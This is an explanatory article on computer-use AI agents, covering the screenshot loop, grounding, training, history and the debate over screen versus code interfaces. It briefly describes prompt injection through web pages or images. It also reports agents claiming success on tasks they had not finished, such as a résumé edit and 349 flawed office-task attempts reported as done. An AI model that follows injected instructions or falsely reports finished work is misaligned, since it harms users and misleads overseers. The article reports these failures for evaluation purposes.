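# Computer-use agents as a route to general-purpose AI

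## How an agent operates a computer through its screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating software, at least partly through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "email the client three possible meeting dates", and the agent opens programs, clicks, types and scrolls until the task is done. It works on the graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, buttons, menus and fields that people use to operate software. Most older automation instead uses a programmatic interface, which lets one program control another without the screen. Examples include command lines and APIs (published sets of commands that a program accepts from other programs).

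Some researchers and companies think that an agent able to use any screen could eventually do any job people do on computers, and that building one is a path to general-purpose AI. Others would rather have AI work through code and direct connections to other software. A third group expects general models to learn to use screens as they get stronger, without special effort.

### The loop

The agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes text and images as input and produces text. A separate program, which developers call the harness, connects the model to the computer. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction. The model returns an action as text, and the harness carries it out with a simulated mouse or keyboard. The harness then takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

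OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the company's first computer-use agent, divides the cycle into perception, reasoning and action. During reasoning, the model writes about what the screenshot shows and what remains to be done, which OpenAI found improves performance. Google's *Computer use* documentation for its Gemini models describes the same cycle. The cycle ends when the model returns an ordinary answer instead of an action, when the harness reaches its step limit, or when the agent hands something back to the user, typically a login or a payment.

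For example, a user might have a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice, a free office program, and ask the agent to change the budget figure in cell B4 from 120 to 150 and save the file. A run could go as follows, using the actions listed in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The coordinates are illustrative and count pixels across and then down from the top left corner of the screenshot.

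| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Screenshot: the spreadsheet is open and B4 shows 120 | left_click at (412, 236) |
| 1 | Screenshot: a border marks B4 as the selected cell | type "150" |
| 2 | Screenshot: B4 shows 150, with the text cursor still in the cell | key "Return" |
| 3 | Screenshot: B4 shows 150 and the total below it has changed | key "ctrl+s" |
| 4 | Screenshot: a dialog asks whether to keep the file in Excel format | left_click at (655, 431), on the button that keeps it |
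| 5 | Screenshot: the dialog has gone | None; the model tells the user that the file is saved |

Real logs look much the same. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) records an early version of Claude copying the prices of two monitors from Amazon into Excel. The model took a screenshot to check that Excel had opened, clicked cell A1 at (138, 546), typed "Product", pressed Tab and typed "Price".

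Step 4 shows why the agent takes a new screenshot after every action. A fixed script that wasn't written to handle the dialog would have stopped there or typed its next entry into the wrong window. But the loop only helps if the model reads the new screenshot correctly. Hu and colleagues tested the agent on 20 hand-picked tasks, and it completed 16. In one failure, it had to replace the name "Janna Gardner" on a résumé. It double-clicked, which selected only the surname, typed the new name over that, and reported success even though "Janna" was still on the page. Anthropic still warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking it.

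Each row of the table requires one call to the model, which makes the method slow. Newer tools therefore accept batched actions. The model could send the click, the typing, Return and ctrl+s together, with a request for a screenshot at the end, and the harness would run them in order and stop at the first that fails. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide says that the preview tool took one action per call, while the current one takes a list. In Anthropic's product announcement *Build production agents with computer use*, a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance software reports that its longest claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13. The drawback is that the model can't see the screen between actions in a batch. A click that lands on B5 instead of B4 does not count as a failure, so the harness goes on to type in the wrong cell and save the file, and the model can discover the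 error only from the final screenshot.

### Observations, actions and grounding

An observation is what the harness gives the model at one step. In the spreadsheet example it is a screenshot, but it can also be text. Browsers and operating systems keep an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen with their names and roles, which screen readers for blind people use. A web page also has HTML source, the code from which the browser draws the page. In both, a button appears as a labelled entry, and the agent can act on that entry without working out where the button is on the screen.

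*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, reviewed 87 agents from papers of 2018 to 2024. Of these, 35 worked from text alone, though by 2024 images had become the most common kind of observation. Sager and colleagues favour images because buttons and menus look much alike everywhere. Labels in a web page's source are optional, and real websites often leave them out or use them inconsistently. The Windows equivalent, a tree of interface elements, is even patchier because developers build Windows programs with many different toolkits.

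The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that screenshots help agents on real websites. On a benchmark of artificial web pages with clean, uniform code, one agent's performance fell by 75% when its designers stopped giving it the text. On tasks from real websites, agents that read only text succeeded less than 10% of the time, while agents that used images succeeded up to 38% of the time. But the agents that used images also ran on large general models such as GPT-4V, so screenshots alone may not account for the gap. Current products combine text and screenshots. Anthropic's web browsing tool, for instance, gives the model the structure of the page alongside the screenshot.

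The action space is the set of actions that the agent may return. Anthropic's has 17 actions, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, key combinations, taking a screenshot and waiting. OpenAI's guide lists nine. Waiting is useful because a program may still be loading when the harness takes a screenshot. These short lists cover nearly any program, since a person using a mouse and keyboard can do little more. Sager and colleagues also describe action spaces in which an agent acts on a named element of a page, writes and runs code, or uses ready-made commands, such as one that sends an email. A ready-made command replaces a series of clicks, but somebody has to build it for each program.

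To click on cell B4, an agent must turn that intention into screen coordinates, such as (412, 236). Finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to is called grounding. A spreadsheet row may be only 20 pixels high, so a small error can change the wrong figure without any warning. Early models that could read images were poor at grounding. Many agents avoided this problem by drawing a numbered box over every button and field, so the model only had to name a number. Anthropic instead trained Claude to count pixels, and it calls that training critical in *Developing a computer use model*. Sager and colleagues expected numbered boxes to become less common as models learned to predict coordinates directly, and the built-in screen tools of Anthropic and OpenAI now use coordinates.

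Image size affects both where an agent clicks and what it can read. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, the Claude 4.6 models accept images of up to 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 megapixels in total, and the system shrinks anything larger before the model receives it. A harness that doesn't correct for the shrinking will click in the wrong place. On a screenshot reduced to half size, B4 sits at (206, 118), and the harness has to double both numbers before it moves the mouse. Small print may become illegible, which is why Anthropic added a zoom action that captures one region at full resolution. As a rough measure of the effect, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, rose from 64.7% to 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, once it received screenshots at their original resolution.

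### Trajectories and hidden state

The spreadsheet table is a trajectory, the record of one attempt at a task. With *i* for the instruction, *o* for an observation and *a* for an action, it reads:

τ = ( *i* ; (*o*₀, *a*₀), (*o*₁, *a*₁), …, (*o*ₙ, *a*ₙ) )

Either a person or a model can produce a trajectory, and one produced by a person is called a demonstration. The agent chooses its next action using a rule called its policy, which takes in the instruction, the latest observation and usually some of the history, and gives a probability for each possible action. Sager and colleagues show why history matters with the example of online shopping, where an agent buying several items must keep track of what it has already put in the cart. But screenshots take up a lot of the model's limited input, so many agents keep a list of past actions and only the last few images, and risk dropping something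 they will need later.

Even a complete history covers only part of the computer's state, which includes every running process and every file on the disk. A screenshot shows only the front window. In the spreadsheet example, it does not show whether a formula on another sheet depends on B4, whether a colleague has meanwhile saved a different version of the file, or what is in the rows below the edge of the window. In another failure that Hu and colleagues recorded, the agent had to find Formula 1 in a menu on the Fox Sports website. The entry was further down the list, but instead of scrolling, the agent went to the account page and ran into a login.

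The harness takes still pictures, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so the agent will also miss a notification that appears and disappears between two pictures. Agents can recover some of the hidden state by scrolling, waiting or opening a file to check it, but this takes extra steps.

An attacker can place instructions in a web page or image that the agent may see in a screenshot, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow these instructions against the user's wishes. It advises running the agent on an isolated machine and having a person confirm consequential steps.

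### How a model learns to act

Imitation learning, often called behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the action recorded in a trajectory. For each step of a person's demonstration, training software gives the model the instruction and the screen at that point, compares the model's predicted click or keystroke with the person's, and adjusts the network to make the recorded action more likely. It repeats this for many thousands of steps. Every step has its own correct answer, so the model can learn from each part of a long task. The method requires recorded demonstrations, and skilled people seldom click on the wrong cell, so their recordings contain little about how to recover from that mistake.

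Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The agent tries a task in a copy of the software that engineers can reset, a program or another model grades the result, and training makes the actions that led to a good grade more likely. Nobody has to record demonstrations, and the agent may find methods that no demonstrator used. But an agent that never succeeds gets no good grades to learn from. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, describe this as a notable problem for web tasks such as booking a flight, where a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence. On a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, a random click hits a button of 100 by 30 pixels about once in 262 tries, and three random clicks hit three such buttons in the right order about once in 18 million tries.

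### From Universe to general models

The 1,024-by-768 screen was from OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform where an agent could use about a thousand games, websites and other programs through the same interface, receiving pixels and sending keyboard and mouse commands. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience from one program in the next and quickly master unfamiliar ones, which it said would be "a major step towards general intelligence".

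Most of the environments were Flash games, simple games that ran in a web browser, and only 100 of those came with a reward signal. Agents did well at games. After an hour of training, one scored +17 out of 21 at a sped-up version of Pong on which human players managed −11. On some of the browser tasks, reinforcement learning struggled to find any successful sequence of actions, so the team solved them by training agents to imitate human demonstrations. OpenAI found it useful more generally to start with imitation and then switch to reinforcement learning.

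*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to the open web. Crowdworkers wrote questions that a real website could answer and demonstrated how to find the answers with mouse and keyboard. The researchers stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on an unchanging offline copy of each site. Agents trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning completed a range of tasks, but the researchers concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

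Developers of early computer-use agents trained each network from scratch and, in OpenAI's description, let it "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials. The network had to learn every convention, such as what the word "submit" means or that a magnifying glass stands for search, from rare rewards or a limited set of demonstrations. It could not apply what it had learned to a new task.

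Large language models supplied the background knowledge that earlier agents lacked. According to Sager and colleagues, the field shifted from agents built around reinforcement learning to agents built on general pretrained models when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. By then, the start-up Adept had taken up the idea of one agent for all software as a route to general intelligence.

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use as a public beta, with an updated version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company had trained the skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the model generalised from them. Claude still completed only 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, the original version of the desktop benchmark, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of its type and 70 to 75% for people. The programmer Simon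 Willison tried the beta and got it to compile and run a C program, but it failed at a Sudoku.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Computer-Using Agent, the model behind its web agent Operator, and raised the OSWorld figure to 38.1%. OpenAI's own trials show more clearly how uneven the agent was. It created a shopping list in a to-do application ten times out of ten, but formatted a short text in an unfamiliar web editor only four times out of ten. One search for a concert hall succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the website's filters, and in three of ten without those hints.

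OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu, a member of the development team, traced the project back to about 2017 and said its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". Chu guessed that training now used roughly 100,000 times more computing power than it did then. This time, the team started with a pretrained model that could already complete tasks at a basic level. They then applied reinforcement learning, on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, to tasks whose results they could grade.

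OpenAI had offered Computer-Using Agent to outside developers as a separate preview model, but GPT-5.4 was its first general-purpose model with computer use built in. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) covered the release on 5 March. GPT-5.4 can respond to screenshots with mouse and keyboard commands or write code that drives a browser directly, and a developer can let it combine the two. Anthropic's general models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5, also accept the screen tools and typically use them alongside tools for running commands and editing files.

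## The case for screen-operating agents as a route to general AI

People who see computer-use agents as a path to general AI tend to make two claims together. The first is that an agent with a single set of mouse and keyboard actions could take on almost any digital task, because nearly all software has a screen interface made for people. The second is that a model trained on people's work at a computer might acquire abilities that finished text can't give it, because that work shows how people arrive at a result. One can accept either claim and reject the other, and they have quite different consequences.

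### The reach argument

The argument needs a definition of general intelligence, and Adept offered an early one. *ACT-1* (2022), which announced Adept's first large model, describes a system able to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". OpenAI supplied a mechanism, saying that its Computer-Using Agent had a "single general action space", the same for every program. It expected this to open up the "long tail" of digital work, the many uncommon tasks for which nobody has built a special connection. In *The Case for GUI Agents* (2026), Ang Li, chief executive of the computer-use agent company Simular, explains why those connections are so often missing.

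Put together, the premises run as follows:

1. Nearly all software has a graphical interface, because people have to use it.
2. Much of it has no programmatic interface, or none that an outside agent may use.
3. One short list of actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, operates all these graphical interfaces.
4. An agent that performs those actions as well as a person can therefore do any task that people do on computers.
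5. A system that can do any such task is generally intelligent.

Most software has a screen, and advocates of screen-operating agents cite many programs that can be operated only through one. In *Simular AI and Computer Use is the Final Frontier in AI*, Leong (2026) interviewed Li, who pointed to logistics firms and insurers that still run Windows programs from perhaps 30 years ago. These programs have no API, and their makers don't plan to add one. Li's claim that such software accounts for "a huge percentage" of digital work is not based on a measurement.

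Ari Weinstein and James Sun, who lead OpenAI's computer-use products, made a similar argument in October 2026 on a podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Z Potentials published the conversation in Chinese as *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026). They said that many American finance programs have no API that extracts data quickly, so a finance team can have an agent read the ledgers on screen, reconcile them and flag odd entries. They see computer use less as a tool for one job than as a general API that the model needs for any job. The more complicated a task is, the more likely it is that some part of it is done on screen.

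OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra the month before. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the need for people to write connectors had held AI back. If each program needs its own connector, the work grows with the number of programs, whereas an agent that can use any screen needs only one connection, to the computer.

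Advocates disagree about how long the screen will matter. Li says he is often asked why anyone should invest in screens if coding agents already handle some 80% of important tasks. He answers that this is like saying people no longer need hands because they can speak. He argues that some jobs take dexterity, and he expects more graphical interfaces as apps become easier to build. Adept predicted in 2022 that most people would soon instruct computers in ordinary language and would come to find today's interfaces as archaic as landline phones. Weinstein and Sun fall somewhere in between, expecting programs written 10 to 40 years ago to stay in use for a good while, alongside new software designed for a hundred people or even for one.

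Li's comparison fits only software whose owner can't or won't provide a programmatic interface, because a developer can add one to a program, whereas a cup will never respond to speech. Li has a separate argument about owners who won't. Companies have built "data walls" around their services, so an agent that relies on APIs gets only what they choose to offer, but an agent that uses the screen can get around this restriction.

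But a company that refuses to offer an API may not welcome the agent on its pages either. Sun said that some websites depend on advertising and earn nothing from visitors that aren't people. OpenAI's first web agent had to hand control back to the user at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. Other sites want agents, and for those OpenAI supports WebMCP, a standard that lets people and agents use the same site together. On sites that cooperate in this way, the agent may get something better than the screen alone.

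The claim that one list of actions is enough has held up well. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Computer-Using Agent scored 58.1% on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shops, forums and similar sites. The best earlier agent to work through screen, mouse and keyboard scored 36.2%, and the best agent specialised for web browsing scored 57.1%. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, OpenAI's agent tied with the best specialised agent at 87%. It thus did at least as well as the specialised agents on web tasks, using an interface that also worked on the desktop.

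An agent with the right actions available can still choose badly among them, though. OpenAI attributed some of its agent's failures to interfaces the agent had rarely met in training, where it fell back on trial and error. Agents have since become far better. *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?* (Serafini, Amble and Zhou, 2026) puts the best score on OSWorld-Verified at 85% in August 2026, up from 42% a year earlier and well above the human score.

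The remaining problem is mostly reliability. Leong remarked that an agent that succeeds once often fails on the second run, and Weinstein described the gap between 97% and 99% reliability as hard to notice but very important. If those figures were success rates for each step, and the agent could never repair a mistake, it would finish a 50-step task about 22% of the time at 97% reliability and about 60% of the time at 99%. Real agents repair some mistakes, so the true gap is smaller, but it widens as tasks get longer.

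### Wide reach and general intelligence

In Adept's definition of general intelligence, "anything a human can do" could mean operating any program a person can operate, or doing any job a person does with those programs. An agent that can operate every program ever written would meet the first standard but not necessarily the second.

Being able to operate software is very different from having the knowledge to use it well. Anyone who can use a mouse can attempt a tax return or a circuit design, but most people would do both badly. In *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*, an account of Astra's first days, Kim (2026) describes asking it for a detailed Space Shuttle in Blender, a 3D modelling program that Kim had never used. Astra researched the subject online, wrote its own scripts, operated Blender and finished the shuttle within ten minutes. Kim could already click and type but lacked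 knowledge of Blender, which Astra either had or could find.

An agent could lack the knowledge and judgement that most jobs require and still meet the definition, if the definition requires only the ability to operate any program. Requiring the ability to do any job would make it a serious standard, at least for work that needs no body. But skill with the screen is a small part of what an agent needs to meet that standard, and the argument includes no explanation of where the rest comes from.

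The reactions to Astra divide along this line. Brockman told reporters that it could do "anything a human can do with a computer without an API", which is close to Adept's wording, and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, agrees that computer use is mostly solved but does not think the result is AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, sets a different standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard compares a system's performance with that of people and does not mention an interface. Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI claims to have reached AGI. Franzen reports that the company thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, writes that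 it isn't officially calling it that.

The better evidence for Astra's general ability comes from tests of mathematics and reasoning rather than office software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar problems. A model could do well on the mathematics without ever having seen a computer screen. These results make it more believable that Astra is generally intelligent, but they don't show that its intelligence came from using a computer.

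Most of the people who make the reach argument sell such agents or invest in companies that build them. Li's essay ends by inviting readers to download Simular's agent, Sai. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page markets Astra to companies as a model that works across websites, desktop programs and internal tools without APIs. Motamedi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, announced Adept's $65 million funding round on behalf of one of the investors and called Adept a "research and product lab". a16z, the firm behind the podcast with Weinstein and Sun, led a $43 million round for Deeptune, which builds training environments for computer use. Weinstein is describing his own product when he says that OpenAI's agent is already faster than an ordinary user. For the point about old software without APIs, who makes the point matters much less, because anyone in an insurer's back office can check it.

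### The learning argument

The claim about learning has an academic source. Su (2025), in *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox*, asks where AI developers will find their next internet-scale supply of data and proposes computer-use agents as the most promising answer. Yu Su, who wrote the essay as a researcher at Ohio State University, does not personally endorse the term AGI and uses it loosely, for the highest ambition that people currently have for AI. The title refers to the old observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Su's argument has five steps:

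1. Language models owe their success mainly to data, more than to any particular hardware, model design or training method.
2. Developers have nearly exhausted the public internet, and the resulting models still can't pursue a goal reliably through a long task.
3. Internet text mostly preserves the finished products of thought, while work at a computer shows the process.
4. Billions of people do varied, purposeful work on computers every day, so the supply is enormous.
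5. Models that learn from this work could therefore acquire the ability that they lack.

Later events have undercut Su's claim about exhausted data more than any other part of the argument. Su took the modest gains of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as evidence that pre-training, the first and largest phase of learning from text, had reached its limits. A year later OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors, and got the results described above. Su's essay also mentions another way forward, reinforcement learning, which had already brought great progress in mathematics and coding, where a model can practise on problems with checkable answers. So a shortage of text does not make computer work indispensable. Computer work could still be valuable, and evidence that Astra learned something general from it would strengthen Su's argument much more than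 Astra's good results weaken it.

The contrast between product and process is the most original part of the essay. In Su's example, a model that has read many research papers can produce a plausible imitation of one, but the papers leave out most of how the researchers got there, including the literature they searched, the hypotheses they dropped, and the failed experiments they reran. Su calls internet data "lossy compressions of cognition". The contrast is a matter of degree, since the internet also holds some records of process, such as forum threads in which people track down a fault together and software project histories that include abandoned changes. But these records come mostly from programmers, and people in other jobs, such as insurance clerks, rarely publish their drafts.

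Recordings could also capture knowledge that nobody has written down. Su's examples are the steps for filing a reimbursement in a company's portal and the approvals that different purchases need. Employees learn these on the job, and even a model trained on the entire internet will not have seen them.

### Actions without reasons

A screen recording also leaves out the reasons for a user's actions. For example, an accountant might open an invoice, move it from "office costs" to "equipment" and save it. The recording shows each click, but not whether the accountant was applying a rule about purchases above a certain price, remembering a phone call from the supplier or correcting a colleague's mistake. A model trained to predict the clicks might learn the rule, but it could just as easily learn to move every invoice from that supplier, which would fit the recording equally well and be wrong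 the next month.

This is harder because the GUI, as Su himself writes, is a "lossy rendering of a hidden program" that shows buttons and fields but not the business rules behind them. A recording therefore omits some of the worker's reasons and some of the software's rules, and a model has to infer both.

A reasonable reply is that text doesn't contain its author's thoughts either, yet language models have learned a great deal from it. Su says that to predict the next word well, a model must internalise the process that produced the text, and he thinks computer use similarly involves more than clicks and typing. With enough recordings, a model should also be able to learn the accountant's rule. Across thousands of invoices, the accountant moves those above the price limit and leaves those below it, whoever the supplier is, so a model that has learned the rule will predict these actions better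 than one that hasn't. The start-up Standard Intelligence is betting on this with video of people's screens. Its investor Sequoia Capital describes the plan in *Standard Intelligence* as being to "let the generality emerge from the data".

The reply works best when the reason was on the screen at some point, perhaps in an email that the accountant read on Tuesday. It fails for the phone call, because even many more recordings would not capture a conversation that was never on the screen. A person could explain that conversation if someone asked at the time.

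An agent can also learn from its own attempts, and Su has this in mind as much as learning from recordings. He calls the digital world a source of "virtually unlimited opportunities for agents to learn", and he doubts that a general agent will acquire a workplace's unwritten knowledge without long learning on the job. Practice avoids the problem of missing reasons, because the agent acts on its own. But the resulting data no longer record how people think, which was the special advantage of computer work. Without that advantage, computer work is one practice environment among several, and the alternatives include mathematics and code, where answers are usually easier to check.

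Su is unsure how far practice will go, and the last step of the learning argument depends on two questions he raises. He asks whether reinforcement learning can give a model new concepts or only reorders what it already does, and whether skills learned in a copy of some software will carry over to real programs that differ from the copy.

### Digital agents before robots

If models need to learn by acting, they could also do so in the physical world, and some companies hope that humanoid robots will lead to general AI. Su expects AGI to appear in the digital world first because a digital agent runs on computers that people already own and needs no new hardware or sensors. It also doesn't have to grasp objects, keep its balance or recharge, and it has no parts that wear out. Developers can change and copy software much faster than they can rebuild a machine.

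This is convincing as a prediction about order. Agents can practise in the digital world with fewer resources, though it is not simpler than the physical world in every respect. Gravity is the same in every warehouse, but every website, as Su himself notes, is a small world with its own changing rules. One shop asks for a login and an address before payment, while another takes the payment first and offers an account afterwards.

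The order in which digital agents and capable robots arrive is also weak evidence of how an agent becomes general. Digital agents could arrive well before robots because language models had already made them intelligent, with no contribution from computer use. Whether such an agent would count as general AI depends on the definition. Adept's definition includes only what people do at a computer, and Li told Leong that he was leaving the physical world aside. People who do physical work, such as nurses and electricians, might want a wider definition.

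### A way to deploy general AI or a way to create it

If the reach claim is the only one that holds, computer use is a way to deploy general AI. The intelligence comes from somewhere else, such as text or practice at mathematics and code, and the screen connects it to the places where people work. Progress on computer use then affects how soon and how widely general AI is useful, but not when it first exists. In the interview with Leong, Li called computer use "the last mile for us to achieve AGI". The phrase fits this reading, perhaps better than he intended, because the last mile of a delivery carries something that has already been made.

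Deployment could still be worth a great deal. Su cites a projection that the digital economy will reach $16.5 trillion by 2028, about 17% of the world's output. He expects much of the gain from agents to come from work that nobody does today because it is too tedious, such as claiming small refunds, appealing insurers' decisions, and fixing dead links on websites. An agent that takes over the tedium makes these jobs worth doing. The projection doesn't estimate how much of the $16.5 trillion agents could affect.

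If both claims hold, computer use is also a way to create general AI. Training on computer work would make a model better at planning, noticing its own mistakes and pursuing a goal for hours, and these gains should carry over to tasks that involve no screen, such as writing a proof or a legal argument. Good recordings of computer work and realistic training environments would then be useful for building general AI as well as a more convenient product. If the gains appear only in software that resembles the training software, the learning claim is doubtful, even if the agent performs well on routine tasks such as filling in forms.

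The learning claim could also hold even if the screen has no special role. Su's definition of a computer-use agent includes APIs, command lines and file systems, because he cares about competent action in the digital world, not the style of interaction. Adept likewise wanted to train on "every software tool, API, and webapp", and its first model acted on the named elements of a web page through a browser extension. A developer who, like Su and Adept, doesn't treat the mouse as essential could train a model on recordings of people at their screens and then have it do the work through code.

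## The case for working through code instead of the screen

A program stores a budget as numbers and labels and displays them as a grid for people to read. An agent that works from screenshots has to turn the grid back into numbers and labels before it can use them, a step that critics of screen-operating agents consider unnecessary. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that the usual design imposes a "human-interaction prior", a built-in assumption that an agent should use a computer the way people do. An agent may locate a field by its coordinates when the program would have supplied the field's name and value, or drag data around when a few lines of code could have processed it.

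Models also have different strengths from people. They learned mostly from text and code, and developers had to train precise clicking separately. People can't read 10,000 rows or write a correct script in a few seconds, so menus and buttons are a sensible compromise for them. A capable model can do both, so making it use an interface designed around human limits restricts it unnecessarily.

Wang and colleagues see their results as echoing the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods with human ways of doing things built in. But Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, cite the same essay in favour of screen-operating agents, which they want to use even for robotics. The lesson can't settle the dispute, because Wang and colleagues consider the mouse to be the human habit, while Aggarwal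 and Welleck think it is the specialised system that engineers build for each job.

### Programmatic interfaces

On the screen, changing cell B4 from 120 to 150 took five actions and six screenshots. An agent can make the same change by running a short Python program from the command line:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook
book = load_workbook("budget.xlsx")
book.active["B4"] = 150
book.save("budget.xlsx")
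```

When an agent edits a spreadsheet file through code, no window opens, so no dialog can interrupt it, and it can't change the wrong cell by clicking a few pixels off. It can change a thousand cells with a loop instead of a thousand clicks. To check the result, it can reopen the file and print the changed cells.

But the program also has weaknesses. It uses openpyxl, a free library for editing Excel files, which stores formulas without calculating them, so the total below B4 has no new value until a spreadsheet program opens the file. If the user already has the budget open in LibreOffice, that window still shows 120.

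An agent can edit a file on its own disk with a script, but an online calendar's data sits on a company's servers, so the agent needs an API that the company provides. With an API, it can add a meeting by sending a single request with the title, time and guests, and it gets back a confirmation or an error message. On the screen, it has to open the calendar, pick the day, fill in each field and click save. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, compares the two kinds of agent in nine respects. According to The Decoder's summary, API agents are more stable and often need only one step, while GUI agents work with more software.

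An agent has to know which calls are available before it can make them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to provide this information. A program that supports MCP publishes a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each, and the harness passes the list to the model. A calendar's list might include a tool called create_event, with fields for the title, start time and guests. According to *A Decade in a Day* (2026), work on MCP mainly makes existing operations easier for agents to find and use.

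MCP also doesn't always use less text than a command line. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared the two using the same model and tasks, counting tokens, the fragments of text that providers measure and charge for. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small model Qwen3-14B made 9.6 calls per task through MCP and 14.2 through the command line. The MCP calls were also shorter, so the model used about half as many tokens with MCP. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it needed 57.1 calls through MCP and 46.9 through the command line, and used about a fifth more tokens with MCP.

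WebMCP brings the same idea to web pages. A site that supports it describes its functions to an agent in the visitor's browser. The agent can then call the search function without looking for the search box, while the visitor still sees the page. In the conversation Z Potentials published, James Sun imagined a traveller who leaves the tedious parts to the agent, browses the hotels personally because that is fun, and then lets the agent handle the payment.

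The reach argument assumes that connectors take a lot of work because somebody has to write one for every program. Models that write code well could weaken that premise. *A Decade in a Day* describes a method for generating agent commands from software made for people, with error messages that an agent can act on and separate commands for reading a document's state. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues give a model only a terminal, a window for typing commands. The model uses it to start browser sessions, explores a website by writing code, and produces a program that can repeat the task. The agent doesn't have to explore the site again unless the site changes.

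### The same office tasks with and without a browser

The clearest figures on cost come from *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis published on 8 December 2026. The study set 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, each with a short brief and input files. A program that used no AI model checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. In the browser runs, the models could take screenshots, click, type, scroll and switch tabs, usually for up to 120 turns. They got no accessibility tree, no text from inside the document and no direct access to the files. In the code runs, they got the same briefs and files but had only three tools, which let them run code, view an image and end the run.

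GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% in the browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code. The difference could hardly have been larger on these tasks, because a model at 98% can gain only two more points.

The costs were much further apart. An attempt by Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. The saving was larger on 25 longer banking tasks that Artificial Analysis also built, which had a median of 10 source files and allowed 350 to 900 turns. Code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra on these tasks, and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. One script can go through ten files in a single call, whereas an agent in a browser has to open each file and page through it, and every screenshot adds to the cost.

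In the browser, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Clicking was rarely the problem, and Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done and mentioned no limitations. A script that reads a cell gets the stored value, so it avoids many of these misreadings.

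Office documents, however, are close to the best case for code. Their formats are well documented, free libraries can edit them, and the models had direct access to the files in the runs that used code. A task inside a company's purchasing system may have none of these advantages.

When an API exists, the gap can be much wider. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compared the two methods on one admin panel, an internal web page where staff manage records. The agent needed 53 steps and 551,000 tokens using the screen, but 8 calls and 12,000 tokens using an API. Reflex has an interest in the result because it makes web development tools and tested an automatically generated API. A single panel is also weak evidence for the factor of 45.

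### Agents that leave the screen

Agents often turn to code even on tests designed for the screen. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks in the original OSWorld and estimated that about 15% need only a terminal, and that in another 30% the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. One of these tasks is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which is tedious by hand but takes a few lines of code. To produce the estimates, one researcher judged every task and another checked a random sample. Epoch AI also found cases where Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded spreadsheet libraries even though its harness had no tool for running code.

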